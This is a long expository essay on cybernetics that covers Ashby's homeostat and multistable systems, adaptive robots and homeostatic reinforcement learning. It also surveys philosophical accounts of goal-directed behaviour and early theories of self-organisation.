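In one of Ashby's own examples, adaptation is gradual. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm, and rejoined them the wrong way round. At first the arm moved without coordination, but it improved until the monkey could get about almost normally. Ashby reasons that crossed nerves present the cerebral cortex with the same problem as a lever that has to be pushed where it used to be pulled. An ultrastable system can adapt to either, which is consistent with the monkey's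 recovery, but a single homeostat would not improve gradually, because it fails completely on one setting and succeeds completely on the next. Ashby concedes that the machine does nothing like a puppy getting steadier on its legs day by day. He also admits that when the homeostat adapts to a new situation it usually destroys its adaptation to the old one, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

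### 3.2 billion centuries

Ashby thought the time that the search takes was a more serious problem. With two environments the method works. While the machine was running, he kept reversing one link and restoring it, and the second setting that the stepping switch reached was stable both ways. But suppose that one arrangement in ten suits any given environment, that the chances are independent, and that finding an arrangement for a single environment takes one second on average. The chance that an arrangement suits N environments is 1 in 10^N, so the average search takes

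t = (1/10) × 10^N seconds.

For three environments, this is 100 seconds. For twenty, it is 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 320 billion years, which is more than twenty times the age of the universe. A machine that ran a million times faster could deal with only six more environments in the same time.

Ashby's solution is to divide the system into partly independent subsystems, so that each can keep the stability it reaches. He considers a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second, under three arrangements. The times below follow from those assumptions.

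| How the 1,000 variables become stable | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes |
| All searching at once, each keeping its success | About 11 seconds |

(Ashby gives about 8 minutes for the one-by-one case and half a second for the parallel case. Both figures are too low, but correcting them doesn't change the argument.) Crystals also form piece by piece. Even the smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into place at once. But a single molecule with the right position and motion can join a crystal that has already started to form, whatever the other molecules in the solution are doing.

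In some animals, parts of the body learn separately. The zoologist George Parker fed a sea anemone on one side of its mouth with pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side took the meat and discarded the paper. When Parker moved to the other side, the tentacles there accepted both until they too had learned the difference.

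But a collection of completely separate parts could never learn anything that needs them to work together. Ashby's example is learning to drive. A beginner who tries to change gear tends to steer towards the pavement. On a straight road, an experienced driver can change gear without disturbing the steering, and steer without disturbing the gear change, but at a sharp corner the driver coordinates slowing, changing gear and steering. The parts therefore have to be connected at some times and not at others.

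Ashby found a way for parts of a system to connect and disconnect without a central controller. An effect can pass through a variable only by changing it. If all the variables between two subsystems are constant, the subsystems are independent, even if wires or nerves run between them. A nerve cell that stays silent until its input passes a threshold is constant most of the time, and so separates its neighbours. When the input rises above the threshold, the cell connects them. Which parts work together therefore depends on the system's current activity. An old adaptation survives new learning if constant variables separate the variables it uses from the step-functions that changed during that learning. Ashby called a system of ultrastable parts with such temporary connections multistable.

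He tried a small version on the homeostat. Bars in two of the units stopped their magnets from moving to one side, so a central unit interacted with the second unit when the central unit's magnet was above the midline and with the third when it was below. The first combination of settings was unstable with the second unit. The next was stable with the second unit but not with the third, and the one after that was stable only with the third. Two changes later, the stepping switch reached a setting that was stable with both and stopped.

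Three magnets are weak evidence for a claim about brains, so the answer rests mainly on the arithmetic. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to tasks in which a part can succeed before the whole does. Dividing the search does not help with a combination lock that gives no sign until every wheel is right. Ashby replies by describing the world animals live in. In an hour, a *Paramecium*, another single-celled pond animal, may meet the surface of the water, a jolt from a falling stone, a patch without oxygen and the juice of a crushed stem. Each affects it only briefly. This reply is reasonable for a pond, but it does not explain how an animal copes with tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another.

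### Robots with vital limits

Ashby suggested that a mobile homeostat could seek out bright places. Battle put the idea into practice with a robot, described in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. A simulated homeostat unit controls each of the robot's two motors. The units have no direct connection, so one can affect the other only by moving the robot and changing what the light sensors receive. The main essential variable is the level of light. The program checks it every three seconds and, if it is too low, draws new connection strengths at random. It also draws new strengths if a motor gets stuck at its limit. A setting that lasts for a minute, or 20 checks, counts as stable.

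The robot reached many stable settings, but in many of them it just spun on the spot. Battle calls these solutions degenerate and concentrates on a more interesting one, in which the robot drove backwards around the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds. The robot's criterion was only a limit on darkness, which spinning met as well as circling did, so the search did not favour the behaviour that an observer would call light-seeking.

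Battle also made the search much smaller. The random draws produced only four of the ten numbers that describe the connections in the circling solution. Battle had fixed the other six, which cut the links between the units, set each unit's feedback on itself and passed on the low-light signal. The program also removed the effect of distance from the directional readings, and if the robot strayed too far, the program drove it back to a set distance from the lamp before the next draw. These were sensible ways to make blind search practical, but they meant that Battle had already solved part of the problem.

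Other robots used gradual changes in individual artificial neurons instead of random draws. Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) describes a simulated robot that steers towards lights. When the activity of one of its neurons goes out of bounds, that neuron's connections start to change according to a local rule. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots that kept reaching lights while their neurons stayed within bounds. He then swapped the left and right sensors, so that the robots' usual steering took them away from lights. The robots could no longer reach the lights, and in most cases their neurons went out of bounds and their connections started to change. After a long period of failure, they reached the lights again. They also recovered when Di Paolo drastically altered the strength of their sensors or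 motors.

No robot had encountered swapped sensors during its evolution, so selection had not prepared the robots to recover from the swap. But it is not obvious why keeping its neurons within bounds should bring a robot to a lamp. The most likely explanation is that Di Paolo's selection had required both at once, and so favoured robots in which the two went together. This connection is not guaranteed, because a robot's neurons could settle down while it drove in circles. And if its neurons stayed within bounds after the swap, nothing would start the change. Di Paolo says that the model leaves a series of questions unsolved.

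In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese addressed the homeostat's tendency to lose old adaptations. They simulated an agent with only three neurons, whose sensors swapped sides every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds. At first the agent reached the light only with normal vision. Over about 10,000 seconds it became able to reach it with swapped vision too, while its success with normal vision stayed high. After that, its neurons stayed within bounds whichever way the sensors were connected. The same neural connections worked in both conditions, so a swap no longer had to trigger new changes.

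This time, however, the experimenters had selected for the ability to adapt. Their scoring favoured agents that did badly with swapped vision in the first half of their lives and well in the second half. The experiment shows that a small network with local rules can adapt to a second condition while staying adapted to the first, but it cannot show that such networks will usually do so without such selection.

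### Reward as the relief of a need

The homeostat and Battle's robot respond to an all-or-nothing signal: a variable is either outside its limits or not. The signal is therefore the same for a setting that almost works as for one that fails badly. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a graded signal. They built on reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, receives a number as a reward after each, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that lead to more reward. A programmer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin instead defined reward as a reduction in need, and need as the distance of the body's variables from their set points.

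Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Measured as ordinary straight-line distance, its need is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it drinks 3 units, the deviations become 3 and 1, the need falls to √10 ≈ 3.16, and the reward is 1.84. If it eats 3 units instead, the deviations become 0 and 4, the need falls to 4, and the reward is 1.00. The same amount of food or water brings a larger reward when it reduces the larger deficit.

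The reward also depends on the animal's condition. If the animal has already made up its food shortage and eats 3 more units, it ends up as far above its set point as it had been below. Its need rises from 4 back to 5, so its reward is −1.00.

An animal cannot accumulate rewards of this kind by getting hungry in order to enjoy eating, because it loses as much reward getting hungry as it gains by eating. In the example, relieving both needs by 3 units earns a total of 4.00 in either order, because the combined need falls from 5 to 1. Most reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, drinking first earns 1.84 + 0.9 × 2.16 ≈ 3.78 and eating first earns 1.00 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.70, so it is better to relieve the larger need first.

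More generally, let D₀ be the need now and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on the needs after each later step. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The present need D₀ is already fixed, so a learner can raise the total only by keeping later needs small. A learner that maximises this reward therefore keeps its body as close as it can to the set points, giving more weight to the near future. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, under their definition, seeking reward and maintaining homeostasis are the same task, which is the definition's main attraction.

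An animal often has to act before its body has registered any relief. *Design for a Brain* mentions thirsty dogs whose gullets opened to the outside, so that the water they swallowed never reached the stomach. They drank about as much water as they lacked and then stopped. Their bodies had registered no relief, so relief cannot explain why they stopped. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the coming relief from the taste and feel of what the animal swallows. The estimate is useful because it comes before the relief would, but it can be wrong, as it was for the dogs.

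In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues used this approach to train large artificial neural networks in simulated bodies. They compared several ways of turning bodily needs into rewards and got the best results by rewarding reductions in need. The trained agents adjusted their behaviour to their internal state, although nobody had written separate rules for each state.

Graded rewards explain how learning can avoid Ashby's billions of centuries, since an action that relieves only part of a need still earns some reward. But a designer has to choose the variables, their set points, the sensors that report them, the available actions and the measure of distance. If need were the sum of the two deviations, it would start at 7, and 3 units of either food or water would earn 3.00, so the reward would not favour relieving the larger need. The set points matter most. If a programmer set the desired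 amount of water at zero, the same learning method would train the agent to dehydrate itself.

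## 1950 to now: what makes behaviour goal-directed

Suppose a programmer trains an agent to dry itself out. Whatever its water level, the agent loses water until it has none, and if refilled, it does so again. It reaches one condition from many starting points and despite disturbances. If that is enough to make the condition a goal, then dryness is the agent's goal. By the same test, a marble in a bowl has a goal, but few people accept that. Since 1950, philosophers and scientists have looked for a definition of goal-directed behaviour that excludes marbles and includes animals, without assuming that everything with a goal has a mind.

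Four cases are useful for testing these definitions: the marble, a pendulum that friction brings to rest, a room thermostat, and a cat watching a mousehole for a mouse that has left. Most people would call the cat goal-directed, reject the marble and the pendulum, and hesitate over the thermostat.

### Definitions based on behaviour

A rat that has learned to run through a maze to its food will swim there if the experimenter floods the maze. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) recounts that Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology, concluded that a list of an animal's responses is really a list of its goals rather than its movements. Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) had already defined the idea exactly, calling it "directive correlation".

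Suppose a torpedo is chasing a ship, and each can turn left or right. When the captain moves the rudder, the ship turns, and the shifting sound of its engines makes the torpedo turn the same way. The two movements are directively correlated with respect to a hit, because the torpedo hits only if they match, and they would have matched whichever way the captain had steered. Sommerhoff also required that the two movements could vary independently without this arrangement, as they do when somebody disconnects the torpedo's steering.

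The marble and the pendulum fail this requirement because physical law ties the force on each to its position. The thermostat passes. A cold night increases both the room's heat loss and, through the sensor, the boiler's output. The room stays at 20 °C only if the two match. The cat fails because none of its movements leads to a mouse.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite (1953) relied on plasticity alone. A system's behaviour is plastic if, from a given state, it would reach the goal under more than one set of outside conditions, and the more such sets there are, the more plastic it is. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), notes that these sets can include different environments as well as different positions in one environment. The cat's waiting now counts as goal-directed, because it would succeed under many conditions, though not the present ones. But so does the behaviour of the marble and the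 pendulum, which come to rest at the same point after many different pushes.

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, looked at how a system's parts compensate for one another. His standard example was the blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. In made-up units, suppose that each hour the muscles release 3 of water into the blood, drinking adds 2, the kidneys remove 4 and sweating removes 1, so gains and losses are both 5. If sweating rises to 2 and nothing else changes, which Nagel calls a primary variation, the blood gets steadily drier. If the muscles now release 3.5 and the kidneys remove 3.5, gains and losses are equal again at 5.5. Nagel calls a system directively organised towards a state if, over some range of primary variations, its other parts change in ways that keep or restore that state. The wider the range, the more directively organised the system is.

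To exclude the marble and the pendulum, Nagel added the condition that each variable must be able, within limits, to take any value whatever the values of the others. When a Watt governor is disconnected from its engine, its arms can hang at any angle whatever the engine's speed. Connecting them makes one depend on the other. Nagel thought a pendulum was different because a law of nature, not a special arrangement, makes its restoring force depend on its deflection.

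### More complicated pendulums

Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) that no condition of this kind works. Nagel had not made clear which variables must be independent, so Bedau tries six versions of the condition.

If a system needs only two independent variables to count as goal-directed, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its motion depends on gravity and on the temperature, which stretches or shrinks the band. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of the blood's water content, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to that water content and not to each other. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing forces excludes almost everything,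 because a goal-directed system works by matching its restoring forces to the disturbing ones.

Nagel later required that the match between disturbance and response come from the system's own structure. Bedau replies that a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on structure, since it stops if someone shatters the bowl. The remaining version requires the link between disturbance and response to be indirect. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with the band's temperature set by the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum's behaviour is still not goal-directed, despite the complicated arrangement.

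Bedau's examples are convincing against any definition that counts variables or links, but they do not rule out a physical difference in energy supply. Powers (1995), who studied living things as control systems, points out that a ball in a bowl returns using only the energy that the disturbance gave it. A control system draws on a separate supply, and a small signal can release a large effect. A thermostat's relay, for example, needs less than a watt to switch on a boiler that produces 20,000 watts. Bedau's elaborate pendulum does not meet this condition. The waterfall powers the magnet, but if the magnet's pull is steady, the bob swings back with no more energy than it took to move it.

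This difference is measurable, but it does not match ordinary judgements of what has a goal. For example, a candle flame that leans in a draught straightens when the draught stops, using energy from the wax. One can exclude the flame by also requiring, as Powers does, that the system sense the variable it controls and compare it with a reference level. The definition then depends on what is inside the system as well as on how it behaves.

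The alternative is to accept that the marble is slightly goal-directed. Tugby points out that Braithwaite and Nagel had already made plasticity and persistence matters of degree. The marble returns to the bottom only while it is in the bowl, whereas a homing missile copes with many more changes. Bedau objects that almost every process would then be goal-directed, so the term would distinguish nothing. But a term that applies to everything can still be useful if it comes in degrees, as temperature does. Temperature has an agreed scale, though, and nobody has produced one for goal-directedness.

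### Missing goals and too many goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems that affect animals more than marbles. The first is the missing goal-object. The cat's mouse, like Perry's pin, is not there to send signals. The second is multiple goals, and it arises from Braithwaite's way of dealing with the empty mousehole. If the cat counts as waiting for a mouse because its behaviour would produce one in other conditions, it also counts as waiting for cream, because some owners would reward its patience with a saucerful. Similarly, if a thermostat keeps the butter soft by keeping a room at 20 °C, soft butter would count as one of its goals too.

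Experiments can sometimes separate such candidates. Larry Wright (1973) gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down every day. Tests with artificial light show that they keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought that the benefit was a steady oxygen supply, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton respond to the light level, but natural selection favoured this behaviour for a benefit that usually comes with staying at that level. A behaviour's goal can therefore differ from its function, the effect for which selection favoured it.

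The same test gives an awkward result for the thermostat, which strictly regulates the temperature of its sensor rather than the room. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the boiler stays off while the room goes cold. By that reasoning, the cat's goal would be the sight and smell of a mouse rather than the mouse. Experiments can show which variable the behaviour controls, but that variable tends to lie close to the sense organs.

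Many philosophers have concluded that the goal must exist in some form inside the system. In *Function and Teleology* (2008), Garson describes proposals by Edward Manier and Frederick Adams that a feedback system is goal-directed if an internal representation of the goal governs it. The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed instead that an evolved program guides every goal-directed process. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Okasha argues that genes respond to their surroundings too much for "program" to be more than a metaphor, and prefers to explain goal-directedness by representation, conscious or not. For example, a salmon can represent its home stream even if the stream has dried up.

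Representation would solve both of Scheffler's problems, since the cat represents a mouse and not a saucer of cream. But requiring it might exclude the regulation of body temperature, a standard example of goal-directedness, because in Imeri's account no component stores the body's normal temperature. Garson describes a further risk, circularity. Because a representation can be wrong, much as an organ can malfunction, philosophers often explain representation in terms of function, but function is one of the things they want to explain in terms of goals.

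Psychologists can test for representation in animals. Okasha describes two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. First, the action must depend on whether the animal still wants the result. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then give it a distaste for that food. If it keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. Second, the animal must notice when the food starts to depend on a different action. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict, because an animal can act on simple desires without understanding what causes what.

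Behaviour that looks planned can also come from a simple rule. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the route first. Experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction from moment to moment according to whether it can see horizontal lines.

### History and benefit

Wright moved the question from what a system is like now to how its behaviour came about. In Wright's account, a thing's function is an effect it has that explains why it is there. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring about the goal and occurs because of that tendency.

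This account handles all four test cases. The cat waits because waiting at mouseholes has caught mice, for this cat or its ancestors. The mouse does not have to be there now, and the cat's goal is not cream, because cream played no part in that history. The marble's rolling is not goal-directed, because it does not depend on earlier marbles having reached the bottom of bowls. The thermostat qualifies because its makers chose its wiring for what it does. The account also allows for frequent failure, since sperm are for fertilising eggs even though very few ever do.

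But the account also covers some things that nobody would call purposive. Garson mentions a stick in a stream that is pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates. The stick is there because it makes the backwash, so by Wright's formula making the backwash is its function. A stricter version requires selection among inherited alternatives, which excludes the stick but also some cases one might want to keep. Suppose everyone in a population already has a gene variant when the environment changes and makes it vital. The variant now persists because of what it does, but there was never an alternative to select against.

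Because Wright's account depends on history, it can also classify two identical systems differently. Suppose one homeostat finds a stable set of connections through its own search, and a visitor turning the dials at random happens to give another homeostat the same set. Both then bring their magnets back to the centre in the same way. By Wright's account, only the first does so because this behaviour keeps the magnets within their limits. This distinction is sensible for explaining why a machine has these connections, but it makes no difference to what either machine will do next.

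Bedau's own answer is that nothing benefits from the marble's movement. An animal might have a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ that helps it keep its balance, or people might use an ordinary marble and bowl to check whether a surface is steady. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but its movement now belongs to a goal-directed system because it does some good. For Bedau, something can be good only for a thing that has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but a steady inflow of water is not good for the whirlpool it maintains in a draining bath.

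The example shows that the same movement can serve a purpose in one setting and none in another. It is less clear that benefit explains the difference, because the balance organ also has an evolutionary history and the instrument has users with plans, so Wright's account leads to the same conclusions. Garson points out that benefit alone is not enough to give something a purpose. The sound of a heart sometimes helps a doctor find a disease and save the patient, but that is a lucky accident, not what the sound is for.

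Bedau considered combining the two views, so that a trait has a purpose if it persists because of the good it did. Garson reports that Bedau did not fully endorse this, because the goodness does not help explain why the trait persists. Natural selection favours whatever increases reproduction, whether or not reproduction is good for anyone.

Nahas builds on objections to cybernetics such as Jonas's and argues that a goal must originate in the agent that has it. On this view, comparing organisms with machines cannot explain the organisms' purposes.

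### Fields, attractors and targets

Since 2012, the biologist Daniel McShea has argued, partly with Gunnar Babcock, that a larger field surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it. A bacterium climbing a chemical gradient can resume its climb after a knock because the gradient is much bigger than the bacterium and still surrounds it. Cells moving through an embryo likewise respond to the chemicals that reach them, and get their direction from gradients that extend over many cells.

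This view fits cases in which components have no representation of the result. It also partly solves the problem of the missing goal, since a gradient can outlast the food that produced it. The cat is harder to explain, because there may be nothing outside it to guide it to an absent mouse. McShea therefore treats wants as larger patterns inside the animal that direct its thoughts and movements. This extension is more speculative, because a field of wanting is harder to measure than a chemical gradient. McShea's view also implies that the marble is slightly goal-directed, with gravity and the bowl as its field. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) warn against reducing such questions to a choice between two opposed answers.

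Heylighen requires a goal to be an attractor far from equilibrium. This condition excludes the marble and the pendulum but includes the thermostat. The account covers negative feedback without requiring it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) think, in *A Matter of Time*, that returning to an attractor is too weak a test for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable pattern, but an outside user decides what counts as success for the thermostat, while the cell's own organisation determines it for the cell. This shows that Heylighen's account leaves open whose goal the system pursues. It does not refute the account as a description of goal-directed behaviour, because López-Díaz and Gershenson use "agency" for something more demanding.

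Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a similar definition without the energy condition. In an optimising system, some part of the world moves predictably from a broad range of starting configurations into a small target set, even if disturbed on the way. Flint counts the thermostat, the boiler and the room together as one system, so the definition doesn't require identifying a component that does the optimising.

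The marble meets Flint's definition, but how strongly depends on how large one takes the target to be. If the bowl is 20 cm across and the target is a disc 2 cm across, the basin has 100 times the area of the target. If the target is 2 mm across, the ratio is 10,000 for the same marble. Flint's definition does not fix how small the target must be. *Defining optimization* raises a more extreme version of the problem, which is that one could take whatever a system happens to do as exactly what it was optimising for. Flint's requirement of a broad basin rules out the simplest version, since a process that reaches its end from only one starting point does not qualify.

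### When an observer can attribute a goal

Another approach is to ask when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it had beliefs and a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a mathematical version of it.

Their observer knows a system's policy, which is how likely it is to take each action after any series of inputs and earlier actions. The observer then imagines an environment that responds to each action with a new input and a signal of success or failure that the system cannot see. The policy is optimal for that environment if no other policy has a better chance of at least one success. In that case, the observer can consistently treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and aimed to succeed there. The environment need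 not be the real one, so the cat can be acting rationally for a world in which the mouse is still in its hole.

Every system has at least one such interpretation, because every policy is optimal in an environment where success is guaranteed. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when some environment makes a policy the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves in full that such an environment exists for every deterministic policy and for no others. For any deterministic policy, one can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it ends all chance of success. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, the policies in it are optimal too, so the mixture is not the only optimal policy.

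A stone that always lies still has a deterministic policy, so by the theorem there is an environment in which lying still is the only rational thing to do. Beliefs and a goal that fit the behaviour can always be found, so finding them is not enough to show that a stone, or anything else, is an agent.

A system's beliefs are also difficult to separate from its goal. Suppose that a system's first action succeeds nine times in ten, but the system cannot tell whether it did. After a success, only action A would succeed next, and after a failure, only action B would. A therefore has a 90 per cent chance of success and B has 10 per cent. But if the goal is to succeed at least once, A leaves the overall chance at 90 per cent, while B raises it to 100 per cent. The system should therefore choose B, just as it would if it were sure that the first action had failed. An observer who did not know that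 one success was enough could easily mistake this choice for evidence of a false belief.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not identify which interpretation is better or more natural. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits of a system's memory and other resources, but these limits complicate the question. In the problem of the absent-minded driver, for example, a driver who cannot remember how many exits have gone by does best to choose partly at random whether to turn off the road.

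### Which cases pass

| Account | Marble and pendulum | Thermostat | Cat at an empty mousehole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerhoff | No | Yes | No |
| Braithwaite | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with too many goals |
| Nagel | Intended no; Bedau disputes it | Yes | Only if success in other conditions counts |
| Internal representation | No | If the dial setting counts | Yes |
| Wright | No | Yes, through its makers | Yes |
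| Bedau | No, unless they benefit someone | Yes, through its users | Yes, if waiting serves its interests |
| McShea | Yes, slightly | Yes | If wants count as fields |
| Heylighen | No | Yes | Only if success in other conditions counts |
| Flint | Yes | Yes, with boiler and room | Only if success in other conditions counts |
| McGregor and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one interpretation of many |

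Some of the disagreements behind the table are factual. Experiments can show whether plankton follow light or oxygen, whether a rat still presses the lever once it dislikes the food, whether a system's recovery uses a separate energy supply, and whether any component stores a target. A system's history is also a matter of fact, though it is often hard to establish.

The dispute over the marble is mostly about how to define "goal-directed". McShea and Heylighen can agree on the gravity, the friction and the shape of the bowl, and predict the same movement. If one calls the marble slightly goal-directed and the other does not, no experiment will settle the disagreement. But a definition can still be more or less useful for a given purpose. Heylighen's is convenient for studying systems that need energy to hold their state, and Wright's for asking why an animal behaves as it does.

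It is partly a factual question whether goal-directed things form a natural kind, a group united by more than our habit of grouping them. Okasha doubts that they do, because we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream from knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog. People also tend to see purposes where there are none, which might explain why the two seem alike. A shared internal mechanism would be good evidence against Okasha's doubt. Bedau's claim that water is good for a plant raises a different difficulty, because two people could agree on every measurement of the plant and on what "goal" means, and still disagree about whether the plant has interests.

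## 1947 to 1977: self-organisation and dissipative structures

Ashby chose the limit that set off the homeostat's search, but he also made a much more general argument in which nobody has to choose anything. In 1962 he claimed that every isolated system with unchanging laws will "develop organisms that are adapted to their environments" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*). The idea goes back to 1947, when he argued in *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex* that a brain whose connections can change in many ways must develop more and more states of equilibrium.

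### Selection by equilibrium

For Ashby, an equilibrium is any state that a system stays in once it gets there. Most states are not equilibria, so a system that moves from an arbitrary state to an equilibrium moves from a large set of possible states to a small one. Ashby called this selection, because the system "rejects some states, by leaving them" and keeps others by staying in them.

A system with ten states, the digits 0 to 9, can illustrate the argument. At each step, the rule squares the digit and keeps only the last digit of the result. Then 2 goes to 4, 4 goes to 6 (from 16), and 6 stays at 6 (from 36). After one step, only 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 are possible. After two steps, only the four equilibria, 0, 1, 5 and 6, are left, although the rule doesn't list which states to eliminate.

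In 1961 Ashby proposed a way to measure this. If all ten digits are equally likely at the start, the uncertainty about the state is 3.32 bits. After two steps, 1 and 6 each have a probability of 0.4, and 0 and 5 each have a probability of 0.1, so the uncertainty falls to 1.72 bits. By this definition, a system is self-organising if the uncertainty about its state falls while the number of states it could in principle occupy stays the same.

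A fixed rule sends each state to exactly one next state, so the number of states still possible can never grow, but it does not have to shrink. If the rule is to add 1 and keep the last digit, all ten digits stay possible for ever and the system never settles. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025) makes the same objection with the physical example of frictionless mechanical systems, some of which behave chaotically and wander over almost every state open to them. Ashby's premise is safer for systems with friction or other losses, but many of those end in a cycle rather than at rest. Shalizi therefore suggests replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor" throughout.

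The larger difficulty is that "adapted" can mean two things. The digit 6 is adapted to the squaring rule only in the sense that it persists when the rule is applied. A dead mouse that has cooled to the temperature of the ground is adapted to its surroundings in the same sense. Ashby's conclusion follows in this sense, but it means only that the states we find later are the ones that last. The tendency to equilibrium alone does not imply that organisms will be adapted in the stronger sense of having features that help them to survive and reproduce.

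Ashby had an answer to the objection about the dead mouse. In a passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 1* (2019), he described lifelessness as almost an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because a single self-reproducing form is enough to start a process that leads further and further away from it. Two thousand million years of eliminating forms that could not survive then left eyes, roots, shells and claws. In *Design for a Brain*, he also counted forms that lead to copies of themselves as specially resistant, and thought that forms that can learn would last better still where conditions change from one generation to the next.

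This explains well why living things look adapted, but the explanation relies mostly on reproduction. It requires forms that copy themselves and variety among the copies. Neither follows from the premise that systems go to equilibrium, and the ten digits will never produce either.

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) describes how a designer could ensure that any equilibrium a system reaches is one the designer wants. If two systems affect each other, the pair can rest only in a state where each of them would rest, so each has what Ashby calls a power of veto. For example, an engineer could build a device that disturbs an economy whenever 100,000 or more people are unemployed. If the pair comes to rest, unemployment must be below 100,000, and the engineer did not need to know which policies would achieve this.

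Ashby measured how much selection the engineer saves. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection. The secretary who then finds the plumber's number in a directory of 50,000 makes a 15.6-bit selection. Likewise, the engineer specifies a condition, and the device searches a much larger set for something that meets it, as the homeostat does. But the economy and the device settle at low unemployment only because the engineer built the device to settle only there. Without the device, the economy might settle with millions out of work, which would also be an equilibrium.

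### Whether a machine can change its own organisation

In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) argued that a machine could both follow fixed laws and reorganise itself, which many people at the time thought impossible. He is usually credited with introducing the term "self-organizing system", although in 1962 he argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can reorganise itself.

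The two claims are compatible. Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes each of a system's states to the next. In the small ultrastable pair described earlier, x and y move away from 0 while b is 2 and return to it after b jumps to −2. An observer who records only x and y sees an unstable organisation become stable without outside interference. Recording b as well reveals a single, unchanging rule that determines both when b jumps and how x and y move.

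The 1962 argument generalises this. If the rule depends on the state of the system, a larger rule that takes the state into account stays the same. If the rule depends on something outside the system, it can change, but the system has not changed it alone. Adding the outside thing to the system leads back to the first case. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby's verdict that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense", meaning that it changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. Ashby did not object to using the term for separate parts that join up. In an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Jeffrey Goldstein adds that Ashby attributed everything new in the homeostat's behaviour to its random resetting, not to an inborn tendency to change.

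The argument is valid, but it is about where to draw the boundary of a system. It does not rule out parts settling into an arrangement that nobody planned, which is what most people now mean by self-organisation.

### Order from noise

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who ran a cybernetics laboratory at the University of Illinois, reached a similar conclusion in *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments* (1960). According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, he argued that an organism and its environment organise themselves only together. He also thought the environment could contribute something other than order.

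Von Foerster's demonstration used small magnetic cubes. On each cube, the three faces that met at one corner had their north poles outwards, and the other three had their south poles outwards. He put the cubes in a box, with glass pebbles to reduce the friction, and shook it. When he opened the box, the cubes had joined into an orderly structure. He called the principle "order from noise" because the shaking had no pattern.

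Shaking can produce order because it breaks weak joints more often than strong ones. If each shake has a 50 per cent chance of breaking a weak joint and a 1 per cent chance of breaking a strong one, and broken joints re-form at once with equal chances of being weak or strong, then each shake makes 25 per cent of the weak joints strong and only 0.5 per cent of the strong ones weak. The proportions settle when about 98 per cent of the joints are strong. Without shaking, joints formed at random would stay half weak and half strong. Shaking violent enough to break every joint each time would also leave them half and half. A moderate amount of shaking therefore produces more order than none or a lot. Ashby had relied on the same effect when he argued that small random disturbances would remove the poorer of a homeostat's stable settings.

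The order depends on von Foerster's choice of how to magnetise the faces as well as on the noise, because that choice determined which joints were strong. Like a crystal, the structure also lasts without further energy once the shaking stops, whereas a living body has to use energy all the time.

### What thermodynamics added

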